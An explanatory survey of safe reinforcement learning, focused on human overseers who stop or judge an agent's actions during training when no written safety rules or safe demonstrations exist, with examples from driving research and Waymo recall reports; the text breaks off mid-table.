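# Human intervention as a safety mechanism in reinforcement-learning training without written safety rules or safe demonstrations

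## What is unsafe about learning by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting, observing the results and receiving a numerical score. It suits tasks where the goal is easy to state but the solution is hard to specify. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of chess, where everybody knows what winning means but it is far from obvious how to win. The agent usually starts with no information about its task, so its early behaviour is close to random, and in some settings a random action can injure someone.

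One answer to this problem is human intervention, in which a person, the overseer, watches the agent during training and stops or replaces an action before it does harm. In two such systems, the overseer judges the agent's actions and need not demonstrate the task. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) presented HIRL (Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning), in which a model trained to imitate the overseer eventually takes over the job. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented MBHI, which adds a model that predicts danger some steps ahead.

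Saunders and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that learns to drive. The car can be slow while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian, even in the first minute of training.

### The car as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical account of an agent that acts step by step in an environment. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, list five components. For the car they could look like this:

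- **States.** A state describes the situation at one moment: the car's position and speed, and where the people near the road are.
- **Actions.** At each step the agent picks one, such as a steering angle and a target speed.
- **Transitions.** P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. It covers the physics of the brakes and also what the pedestrian does next.
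- **Reward.** r(s, a) is the score for one step, say the metres covered.
- **Discount factor.** γ is a number from 0 up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away has weight γᵗ.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The state should therefore include the car's speed, because a still photograph of the road does not show whether the car is about to stop.

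A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest value, which is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a starting state s:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a real two-seat electric car with a safety driver who could take control. The state was a camera image plus the car's speed and steering angle. The reward was forward speed, and an episode (one training run) ended when the driver took over, so the value of a state was in effect the distance the car would travel before that happened. On a 250-metre private road, a random policy needed the driver about every 7 metres. After 11 training episodes, or 15 minutes, the car drove the full distance alone. Apart from a speed limit of 10 km/h, the car's only information about danger came from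 the driver's decisions to take over.

### Why the first error has to happen

Kendall and colleagues used a model-free method. A model-free agent does not learn how the world works. It estimates directly how good each action is in each state, a quantity written Q(s, a), and corrects the estimate after every step. In Q-learning, the textbook version, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

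where α sets the size of the correction and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracket compares the old estimate with what the agent has just experienced.

Suppose the car approaches a person on a crossing and has never hit anyone. Its estimate for "keep going" is based on all the earlier times it kept going and gained distance. Its estimate for "brake" is lower, because braking reduces the distance it covers. So the car keeps going, and its estimate for "keep going" falls only in the update after the collision. More generally, Saunders and colleagues state that a model-free agent without prior knowledge avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one.

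A neural network generalises, so a collision with a traffic cone might lower the agent's estimate of the reward for colliding with a person. But the agent still needs a first error to generalise from. A huge penalty in the reward does not help either, because the agent finds out about the penalty by incurring it. Errors can also recur, because many agents explore by occasionally choosing a random action. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out that this randomness can keep causing failures after the learning is over.

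Much of learning theory avoids this difficulty by assumption. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that work on reinforcement learning typically supposes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the environment resets at the start of each episode. Such resets are possible in a simulator but not on a real street.

A model-based agent, by contrast, first estimates the transitions and rewards and then plans using this learned model. From safe driving it can learn how speed, braking and distance are related, and so predict a collision without ever having experienced one. Saunders and colleagues compare this with chemists, who know to avoid certain substances even if no human has ever been exposed to them.

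A learned model is a real advantage, but it does not remove the need for outside knowledge. It is reliable only near the data it was trained on, and a careful agent collects data only where it is already safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that such an agent can enlarge its safe region only if data from inside the region also reveal something about the environment outside it. This requires a continuity assumption, that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. They add that with no prior model at all, safe exploration (learning about an environment without ever violating a safety limit) is almost impossible. Outside knowledge is needed even when predictions are accurate. A model of the transitions may correctly forecast that the car and the pedestrian will be in the same place two seconds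 from now, but nothing in the transitions marks that state as unacceptable, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

### Catastrophe as a verdict

Saunders and colleagues deliberately give no formula for catastrophe. They count an action as catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, including at the start of training. Only the overseer's judgment matters, so a catastrophe need not cause any harm. In one experiment, with the video game Pong, they declared it a catastrophe for the agent's paddle to come close to the bottom of the screen, even though this does no harm in the game.

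Plaut and colleagues define a catastrophe by the damage rather than by the overseer's verdict. They count any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. The two definitions agree in the pedestrian example, but they can differ in other cases, since an overseer may forbid a scratch that a garage could repair or fail to notice a permanent harm. The overseer's verdict is practical because someone can give it while the agent is waiting to act, but relying on it makes training only as safe as the overseer's judgement is good.

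Poor performance is different from catastrophe. A car that drives too slowly or takes a corner clumsily loses reward, and it needs such experiences to improve. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so one terrible step among a thousand hardly changes the total. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply each step's probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened so far, to get the chance of completing the whole run safely. A car that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step has only about a 37 per cent chance of safely completing a thousand steps. If the probability at any step is zero, so is the product, however well the car drives the rest of the time.

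### How early the last chance comes

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if changing the last action before it is enough to avert it. In Pong, for example, the paddle can still move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point often cannot be prevented that late, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. A catastrophe is non-local if only a change several steps earlier can avert it.

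Whether an agent can avoid a catastrophe at the last moment or must act earlier depends on how quickly it can change course. A car that creeps along can stop almost at once. At 50 km/h, with brakes that slow it by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about two seconds and 14 metres. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, it must start braking about twenty decisions before it would hit a pedestrian. Xu and colleagues tested this difference in two simulated tasks in which a puck must reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step in both tasks, but from that speed it can stop in a single step in one task and needs 13 steps in the other, where it can slow by only 0.002 per step.

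Non-local catastrophes make it hard to tell which action was the mistake. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a row of states in which every action leads to the next state, with a catastrophe at the end. The mistake was the action that led into the row, although the final transition looks like the unsafe one. Finding the mistake is even harder when chance determines whether the same action ends in catastrophe.

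Yang and colleagues define a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraint and every pair leads to a state for which the set contains another action. An agent inside the zone can therefore stay safe indefinitely. A car travelling at 50 km/h five metres from a pedestrian has not hit anybody, but it is already outside the zone. An overseer who checks only whether a collision has occurred will intervene too late.

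The distinction also determines how much the overseer has to know. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, so their overseers had to recognise imminent danger and choose an action that averted it, but didn't need to be good at the game. They expected driving to involve both types of catastrophe and HIRL to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

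### Safe during training, or safe afterwards

"Safe reinforcement learning" can refer to the finished policy, the training that produced it, or both. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez allow for all three by including "the learning and/or deployment processes" in their definition. Safe exploration is stricter, since Yang and colleagues define it as requiring every intermediate policy, as well as the final one, to satisfy the safety constraints.

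A policy that performs well after training can have been dangerous while it was learning. The car of Kendall and colleagues finished with a test drive that needed no intervention, but a human driver had to cut short episodes during training. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in a newer system that also trains on a real vehicle. The policy starts out random, and human intervention dominates early training, then becomes rarer as the policy improves. Without the driver, training might conceivably produce an equally good policy, but only after collisions.

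Training in a simulator would avoid the problem, and there is little reason to train any other way when a faithful simulator exists. Yang and colleagues note that robotics and autonomous driving rarely have one. Saunders and colleagues add that people are very hard to simulate because they change their behaviour in response to the machine, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

### Three sources of knowledge about danger

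Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez conclude that no agent can completely avoid undesirable consequences without outside knowledge of its environment. Leaving simulators aside, that knowledge can be a written constraint, a demonstration or a person's judgment.

A written constraint is a condition that a computer can check at every step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a toy car learns to drive round a block without hitting the walls. A program called a shield works out from the car's state which walls are less than 60 pixels away and rules out unsafe actions. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions a constraint that penalizes the car when a pedestrian enters a safety buffer around it, and a person had to choose the size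 of that buffer beforehand.

A demonstration is a recorded example of someone or something performing the task, which the agent can copy. In Li and colleagues' system, the overseer provides demonstrations by takeover, which means intervening and then steering for a while. The algorithm stores the human's action, labeled with a value of 1, and the agent's, labeled −1, so the agent learns what was wrong and what to do instead.

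When a person only judges whether a state or proposed action is safe, the agent gets less information than it would from a written safety rule or a safe demonstration.

In appendix F of their paper, Xu and colleagues describe a setting in which people can only judge whether the current state is safe. The safety constraints are subjective and hard to state explicitly, and there are no demonstrations or recorded trajectories, not even mediocre ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they also rule out having a harmless environment to practise in. Let c(s) equal 1 if the overseer would call state s unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The agent should find a high-value policy while keeping c(s) = 0 at every step, including the first step of training. Nobody has a formula for c, and the only direct way to find its value for a given state is to ask the overseer.

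Xu and colleagues write that without written safety rules or safe demonstrations, a human in the loop "seems to be the only way" to guarantee safety during training. This seems right, since the agent needs outside knowledge and the other sources are missing, but it does not show that a human is enough. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. They prove that in the worst case an algorithm must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent can learn, and that advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also describes an agent that comes to perform nearly as well as its mentor and needs less and less help,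 although some of its errors would be irreparable. But the mentor of Plaut and colleagues answers each question with an action to take, so their guarantee does not directly apply to an overseer who can only say "unsafe".

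## Why may there be neither written safety rules nor safe examples?

When engineers can write down what is unsafe, they usually describe the task as a constrained Markov decision process. This adds a cost function and a budget to the ordinary states, actions and rewards. The cost function c(s, a) is a formula that scores how unsafe it is to take action a in state s, and the budget d is the largest total cost that the engineers will accept. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

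E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t. A simpler approach would be to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens, but then someone has to choose the size of the penalty. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, point out that a low collision penalty can make an agent reckless, while a high one can discourage it from exploring. With a budget, the agent cannot make up for extra harm by earning more reward.

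But the budget limits only the average cost. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the drive, everything else costs nothing, and there is no discounting. A budget of 0.01 permits, on average, one collision in every hundred drives. Only a budget of zero rules out a catastrophe. Costs are never negative, so their expected sum is zero only if the policy has no chance of incurring any.

Some methods for such problems do not stay within the budget during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) compares its algorithm with two standard ones that give no safety guarantee while the agent learns. All of these methods need someone to supply the costs.

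### A cost function for the car

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses driving as an example of a task whose cost function isn't easy to write, even though its reward can be based on just travel time.

A natural first attempt at a cost function sets c = 1 whenever the car touches something and c = 0 otherwise. This assigns the same cost to hitting a plastic bag as to hitting a child, and only after the harm is done. The next attempt might set c = 1 whenever the car comes within two metres of anything solid. The car then cannot pass a parked van in a narrow street, but it may drive at 50 km/h three metres from a child on the kerb.

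So the distance has to grow with speed. A car travelling at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate b, needs v²/(2b) to stop. At 50 km/h, that is the earlier figure of 14 metres when b is 7 m/s², but about 24 metres if rain reduces b to 4 m/s². The formula therefore needs the current value of b, and a camera does not measure how well the tyres grip a wet road.

Stopping distance also covers only one kind of danger. Chirra and colleagues mention aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, which can be unsafe even if nobody has to brake. They add that the formula must account for every other vehicle and pedestrian in the scene, so it may require a lot of computation even after someone has written it.

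Companies with large engineering teams have the same difficulties. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has filed several recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The recalls concern finished driving software rather than a cost function for training, but anyone writing a cost function would have to settle many of the same questions.

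Some hazards turn up where nobody expected them. ABC News reported in *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* that a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 672 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, such a collision could happen if the pole stood within the boundaries of the road with no hard road edge on the map to separate it from the driveable surface, it lay in the car's intended path, and the perception system gave it a "low damage score". The damage score, which is close to what a cost function provides, was wrong for this pole.

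Safety thresholds can depend on context. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, could slow down without stopping when they detected a flooded lane where the water might be too deep to cross. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but it may not be enough if the water is deep or the car is moving fast.

A cost function also has to work with the available sensor data. A rule such as "drive slowly in construction zones" is useless if the car does not recognise the zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives this failure as one of two causes of cars entering construction zones on freeways at speed. The other is that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. A formula that combines several kinds of cost must also weight them correctly.

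Even a rule that fits into one sentence can be programmed incorrectly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Engineers can repair such gaps once they know about them. For example, Waymo updated its software and map after the collision with the pole. But improving a cost function after each accident is a form of trial and error, which is not good enough if the first error must not happen.

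### Three meanings of "subjective"

Xu and colleagues also object to explicit cost functions because "safety is subjective and always vague". This can mean that knowledge about safety is tacit (people have it but cannot state it), that it is personal (people differ), or that it is vague (there is no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe). A person's verdict helps much more with tacit knowledge than with disagreement or vagueness.

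Safety knowledge may be tacit. In Xu and colleagues' example, an overseer brakes when they judge that the car is about to crash, and they base that judgement on a feeling rather than a model of the vehicle's motion. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) states more generally that in many settings the constraints are part of the experts' skill, and the experts cannot express them. Human intervention suits such settings because the overseer only has to recognise danger, not explain it. The drawback is that each judgement covers only one case, so a general rule still has to be derived from many judgements.

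Safety rules can also be hard to write because the terms are vague. No particular distance marks the point at which following another car becomes tailgating, so an overseer who must answer "safe" or "unsafe" has to choose a cutoff. The agent gets a usable answer, but the same overseer might choose a different cutoff an hour later. The strict definition of catastrophe that Saunders and colleagues use partly avoids this problem, because doubtful cases then count as merely poor driving, which the agent is allowed to try. This works if the doubtful cases are in fact tolerable.

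A verdict helps least with differences between people's standards, because it reflects only one person's standard, and another overseer might have taught the agent a different one. Chirra and colleagues mention such differences in driving but don't measure them. Researchers have measured them for AI-generated content.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) used safety ratings of images that AI systems had produced from written prompts. Real safety evaluations often average only three to five ratings per image. To simulate this, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from all the other raters, then looked for images that the group would very probably flag as unsafe and the rest would pass. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged for bias between 24 and 28 images that the other groups marked as safe. Raters' age made no large difference for explicit and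 violent images. The choice of raters can therefore reverse a verdict even when five ratings are averaged, but how often this happens depends on the type of harm.

Individual ratings can differ even more. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), people used a five-point scale to rate an image made for the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory". One person called it very safe, four mostly safe, fourteen slightly unsafe, ten mostly unsafe and six very unsafe.

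*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which raters' individual behaviour or moral values predicted their verdicts better than their demographic group did. Two overseers of the same age and background may therefore still disagree. People who follow different rules can also reach the same verdicts. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred rules from people's ratings of chatbot conversations and found that, for some groups, the distinctive rules mostly applied to conversations on which the groups agreed. This slightly favours asking overseers for verdicts instead of rules.

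People presumably agree more about whether a car is heading for a pedestrian than about whether a picture is offensive. The HIRL experiments cannot confirm this, because the overseers were two of the paper's authors, who had decided in advance what would count as a catastrophe.

### Working out the constraint from safe behaviour

If nobody can state the constraint, the agent might still infer it from the behavior of people who respect it. For example, if a driver who wants to arrive quickly regularly takes a detour although a shorter street is open, something is probably wrong with the shorter street.

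Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates this reasoning. It finds the best policy under its current guess at the constraints, then revises the guess to give the demonstrated behaviour a low penalty and other behaviour a high one, and repeats both steps. Many sets of constraints can explain the same behaviour, so these methods look for the smallest set.

The inference works only if the algorithm can identify the driver's goal. If the driver took the detour for the view, the algorithm will infer a danger that doesn't exist. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) similarly criticizes such methods for needing task and safety to be separate from the outset, for example because the reward behind the demonstrations is known.

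Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid that assumption. They describe each policy by a list f of features, such as the expected time spent close behind another car, and assume that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. The weights w are unknown. If two policies with features f₁ and f₂ both stay within the budget, then so does any mixture of them, because for every λ between 0 and 1

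w·(λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂) = λ(w·f₁) + (1 − λ)(w·f₂) ≤ d

Lindner and colleagues prove that any mixture of safe demonstrations is safe, and that no other policy can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For example, suppose one safe driver spends on average 2 seconds per trip close behind another car and 10 seconds above 50 km/h, while a second safe driver spends 6 and 2 seconds. A policy with 4 and 6 seconds is halfway between them, so it is safe however the unknown safety rules weight the two times. The proof does not cover a policy with 2 and 2 seconds, although most people would call it safer than both drivers, because the two demonstrations don't show that less time is better.

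The method was tested in a simulated four-way junction. In one test, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the car then had to go straight on. Whenever the algorithm found a policy within the safe region, that policy really was safe. When it found none, the car stood still before the junction. The algorithm needed about 200 demonstrations to find policies that also earned a high reward.

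The result is impressive, but it relied on much prior knowledge about safety. A program generated the demonstrations by optimising them under the true constraints. The feature list already included indicators for crashing and leaving the road, so the algorithm only had to learn how the limits depend on these features. If nobody thought to include a feature for flooded lanes, the algorithm could not learn weights that keep the car out of them.

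SafeQIL, the algorithm of Papadopoulos and Vouros, in effect treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe instead of trying to recover the constraints. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty of log φ(s) in unfamiliar ones. This penalty grows as the state becomes less like anything demonstrated. The algorithm also holds down its value estimates in unfamiliar states, so that they tend not to exceed the value of the most similar demonstrated state.

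A person used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, and none of the demonstrations violated a constraint. The table compares the person with SafeQIL after training and with the same underlying algorithm without safety measures.

| Task | Person: reward / cost | SafeQIL: reward / cost | No safety measures: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | 27.5 / 49 |
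| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 58.8 / 392 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | 19.5 / 299 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | 1.5 / 245 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost in every task, but never to zero, even though all its examples were flawless. These figures are for the finished policy and don't cover training, when the agent acted in the environment with nobody to stop it.

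The remaining cost likely arises because an imitator never copies perfectly, and a small deviation leads to states in which no demonstrator has shown what to do. Saunders and colleagues warn that any difference between the human's policy and the learned one can cause unsafe actions, and that later reinforcement learning can bring back catastrophic behaviour. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) also acknowledges that small divergences from the expert may be costly, and assumes an expert who performs the task almost optimally.

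### When nobody can provide the examples

Driving is a poor illustration of a task without safe examples, because millions of people drive safely every day and, as Lindner and colleagues point out, researchers can record them.

Sometimes there are no safe demonstrations because nobody can do the task. Pham and colleagues mention robots that handle heavy loads or work to an accuracy of less than a millimetre. People want to automate such jobs because they struggle with them. A person who cannot place a part to within a tenth of a millimetre may still see that the robot arm is about to hit a colleague.

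In other cases, a person can do the task but cannot give the agent a usable demonstration because their bodies differ. Chirra and colleagues give the example of a robot whose build differs from a human's, so that human movements do not translate into commands for its joints. Judgements about the result depend less on the robot's build. In Chirra and colleagues' experiments, a cost function learned from safety labels could also be used to train an agent with a different build.

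Demonstrations can also be plentiful but never come near the limits of safe behavior. Good drivers keep well away from danger, so their records do not show how much closer they could have gone. Pham and colleagues met this problem in a simulated maze. A person steered the agent safely through it 500 times, but the researchers also needed unsafe examples to learn constraints on the agent's actions. They generated these by sampling moves that led straight into a wall or a hole and by reversing the person's steps. This produced 7,228 safe and 15,994 unsafe examples, but they note that it worked only because the environment was so simple. On a real road, somebody would have to produce the unsafe examples or judge a proposed action before the car carried it out.

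### Is a person really the only way?

Xu and colleagues did not test their claim about the human in the loop under the conditions it assumes. They labelled only the obstacles as unsafe, and a line of code could have labelled them too. This problem is hard to avoid, because a computer can count catastrophes only if someone has given it a formula for them. The case for the claim therefore has to rest on the fact that each alternative presupposes something.

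Errors in a simulator are harmless, but someone still has to specify which simulated events are unsafe. The cost function that was missing on the road is therefore missing in the simulator too. A person could watch simulated crashes and judge them, which would be a good use of a simulator but would still require human judgment.

An agent can also learn the constraints from its own failures. CERES, the algorithm of Pham and colleagues, lets an agent explore until it fails. The last action before the failure was clearly unsafe, and actions long before it were clearly safe. To sort the actions in between, the algorithm puts a second agent into the states they led to and rewards it only for surviving. If the second agent survives for a set number of steps, the action that led to its starting state was recoverable, and so were all earlier ones. If it fails in several attempts, that action and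 all later ones count as unsafe. A neural network learns limits on the agent's actions from these labels, and the system replaces any action outside the limits with the nearest permitted one.

This method needs no human judgement during training, and it can find the point of no return, which a human overseer might misjudge. But it requires a way to detect each failure and to restore the environment to an earlier state. Above all, the agent must fail during training, and some real-world failures, such as hitting a pedestrian, cannot be undone. Pham and colleagues used the method in simulated mazes, where these requirements are easy to meet, and left tasks with ambiguous criteria for failure to future work.

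A safe starting policy is a more serious rival, because it can protect the agent from the first step. Wendl and colleagues give their agent a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or from old data. Before each action, their algorithm SOOPER adds up the discounted cost so far and a pessimistic forecast Q(s, a) of the cost still to come if the agent takes action a and the cautious policy then takes over. The agent may act only if

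(cost so far) + γᵗQ(s, a) < d

Otherwise the cautious policy takes control. This resembles human intervention, with the cautious policy in place of the overseer. Wendl and colleagues prove that this method keeps the expected cost within the budget throughout training, with high probability. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. In five training runs, the car stayed within the budget and eventually earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

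So training on a real machine can be safe without a person who judges each action. However, SOOPER needs a cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model of the environment, and a cost signal at every step. If that signal can come only from a person's judgement, a person must still judge every step. The guarantee also covers only the expected total cost. Constraints on particular states would be closer to a ban on catastrophes, but Wendl and colleagues leave them to future work.

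The claim therefore holds against these three alternatives, since each depends on something the setting excludes. But it needs two amendments. One is that a human in the loop must be able to stop the agent. Chirra and colleagues also rely on a person's judgement, but their evaluator looks at recorded behaviour between rounds of training, because the agent may have to act too quickly for anyone to be consulted. Any unsafe action has already happened by the time the evaluator sees it.

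The overseer also need not be human. Xu and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues to support their claim, but the earlier paper also allows for an automated overseer that is as reliable as a human at preventing catastrophes. Such an overseer would need to know what people find unacceptable, so people would supply their judgement before training instead of during it.

Automated judges of text already come fairly close to human verdicts. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compared one with human annotators on 152 chatbot responses, half of which the judge had labelled safe and half unsafe. The judge was stricter than the annotators, who relabelled about 11 per cent of the "unsafe" responses as safe. Wrongly labelling a response safe matters more for preventing catastrophes, and the annotators disagreed with fewer than 2 per cent of the judge's "safe" labels. That rate is low for a chatbot filter,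 but if an agent took ten actions a second and they were as hard to judge, the judge would make such an error within seconds.

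## What does a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" tell the agent?

People can often recognise a danger that they could not get out of themselves. A passenger in a skidding car only has to decide whether the situation is dangerous, while the driver has to pick one action out of many within a fraction of a second and then follow it with other suitable ones.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people correct a robot once they have noticed trouble. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks and took over when they saw fit. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and scored the corrections using its estimates of how promising each action was. The corrections scored worse than both the reference policy's actions and ordinary human demonstrations. The supervisors mostly reacted to a lack of progress, not to danger, so the result is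 only indirect evidence about emergencies, though an emergency usually leaves even less time to find a good correction.

A verdict also conveys less information than a demonstration. Suppose the car can choose among ten actions and the overseer singles out one by demonstrating braking. If the overseer only calls "keep going" unsafe, nine actions remain, and some of them, such as swerving into oncoming traffic, may be worse. Choosing one of ten equally likely actions conveys log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while a yes-or-no answer conveys at most 1 bit, and much less if it is predictable. If one proposed action in a hundred is unsafe, a verdict conveys about 0.08 bits on average.

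A verdict tells the agent what to stop doing but not what to do instead. This can also be an advantage, because the agent is free to find a better solution than the overseer knows, instead of copying the overseer's correction and the overseer's clumsiness with it.

### Five forms of feedback

The table compares five forms of feedback for a run of 1,000 steps. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in a run.

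| Form | Judgements needed | What the agent still has to work out | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a state | 1,000 | Which actions lead to that state | Usually once the agent is there |
| Label on a proposed action | 1,000 | Which action to take instead | Before the action |
| Stop signal | At most 1, but the person must watch throughout | Which danger ahead prompted the stop | During the run |
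| Label on a whole trajectory | 1 | Which steps were unsafe | After the run |
| Comparison of two trajectories | 1 for every two runs | Which steps made the difference, and whether either run was acceptable | After both runs |

Labeling a state unsafe can rule out many actions at once, because any action that leads to that state is also unsafe. The agent can use the label this way only if it can predict where its actions lead. If the overseer labels proposed actions instead, the overseer makes that prediction. But the overseer may have to judge the same action again in every new situation, since accelerating is safe on an empty road but not at a crossing.

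A verdict can prevent harm only if it arrives before the agent carries out the harmful action. A label on a proposed action arrives in time if the agent waits for it before acting. A label on the current state arrives in time if the state is a warning, such as the car being too close to the kerb, but not if it is the collision itself.

A stop signal prevents whatever has not happened yet, but its meaning is less obvious. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a formula for the probability that a person stops an agent in state s:

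P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …])

Here cₜ is the cost, or danger, t steps from now if the agent continues with policy π. The numbers α and γ describe how cautious the person is, so this γ need not equal the agent's discount factor. Suppose α is 1 and the agent is certain to hit a hazard 50 steps from now, which has a cost of 1 and is the only danger. A person with γ = 0.98 has about a 31 per cent chance of stopping the agent at this step, while a person with γ = 0.9 has a chance of about half a per cent.

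A stop shows only that the person expects danger somewhere ahead, given what they believe the agent will do. The current state may be safe, so the learner has to infer the dangerous states from many stops and from the runs in which nobody stopped it.

To check the formula, Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch nine recorded runs and say whether and when they would have stopped the agent. The researchers compared the answers for four runs with the formula's stop times at four values of γ. In three of these runs, the volunteers' median time was close to at least one of the formula's times. This is a lenient test, because a different γ may fit each run. The learning experiment used a simulated teacher instead of people, and this teacher followed the formula, so it behaved as the learner assumed.

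### One label for a whole run

Someone who labels only whole trajectories gives one verdict for perhaps a thousand decisions, and the agent has to work out which of them made the trajectory unsafe. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

In RLSF, the method of Chirra and colleagues, the evaluator calls a segment of a run unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The segment can be a single step or the entire run. The algorithm then gives every state in the segment the segment's label and estimates the probability that a state is safe as

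p = g / (g + b)

where g and b are the state's frequencies in safe and unsafe segments. A state counts as unsafe if p is below one half.

If the labels are correct, an unsafe state never occurs in a segment labelled safe, so with enough data the algorithm classifies it as unsafe. Its only errors are safe states that it also classifies as unsafe. For example, if the car passes the same harmless bend in 30 safe drives and in 70 drives that later end in a collision, the estimated probability that the bend is safe is 0.3, so the algorithm teaches the car to avoid it. Shorter segments reduce this error, but it is certain to disappear only when the evaluator labels every step.

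Chirra and colleagues used labels on whole runs in seven simulated tasks, where RLSF mostly learned safe policies. But they needed a label for every step in the tasks with small obstacles and in simulated driving. The untrained car drove so dangerously that any long segment would have been labelled unsafe, and RLSF cannot learn from labels that are all the same. So they could not save human effort by labelling longer segments in driving, the task where safety mattered most. A script supplied all the labels, so the experiments do not show how consistently people would have given them.

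RLSF also needs to know the budget. Low and Kumar (2025) drop this requirement in *TRACES*. Their method, TraCeS, receives only a safe or unsafe label for each run or part of a run, and has to learn both what counts as a violation and how many are too many.

TraCeS estimates the probability that a run is safe as a product with one factor for each step:

P(run is safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Each factor pₜ is the probability that the run is safe up to step t, divided by the probability that it is safe up to step t−1. For example, if the estimated probability is 0.95 after one step, 0.95 after two and 0.38 after three, then p₂ is 1 and p₃ is 0.4, so the third step gets most of the blame. No factor can exceed 1, because the method assumes that later actions cannot undo earlier harm. The neural network that estimates the factors also keeps a summary of the run so far, because a violation that is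 tolerable early on may exceed the budget later.

The agent then maximises its reward subject to

E[log p₁ + γ log p₂ + γ² log p₃ + …] ≥ log d

where d is the share of runs that should be safe. Low and Kumar set d to 0.9, because a value of 1 would make the agent very conservative. That target is far too low if an unsafe run means an injured pedestrian.

TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated control tasks. A script counted at most one violation per step and labelled a run unsafe if the total exceeded 25. For four of the tasks, the table compares TraCeS with a standard algorithm that was told about every violation and knew the limit. Each result is an average over eight training runs.

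| Task | Violations and limit known: reward / violations | TraCeS: reward / violations | Runs labelled for TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot moving in a circle | 46.6 / 21.5 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 5,830 |
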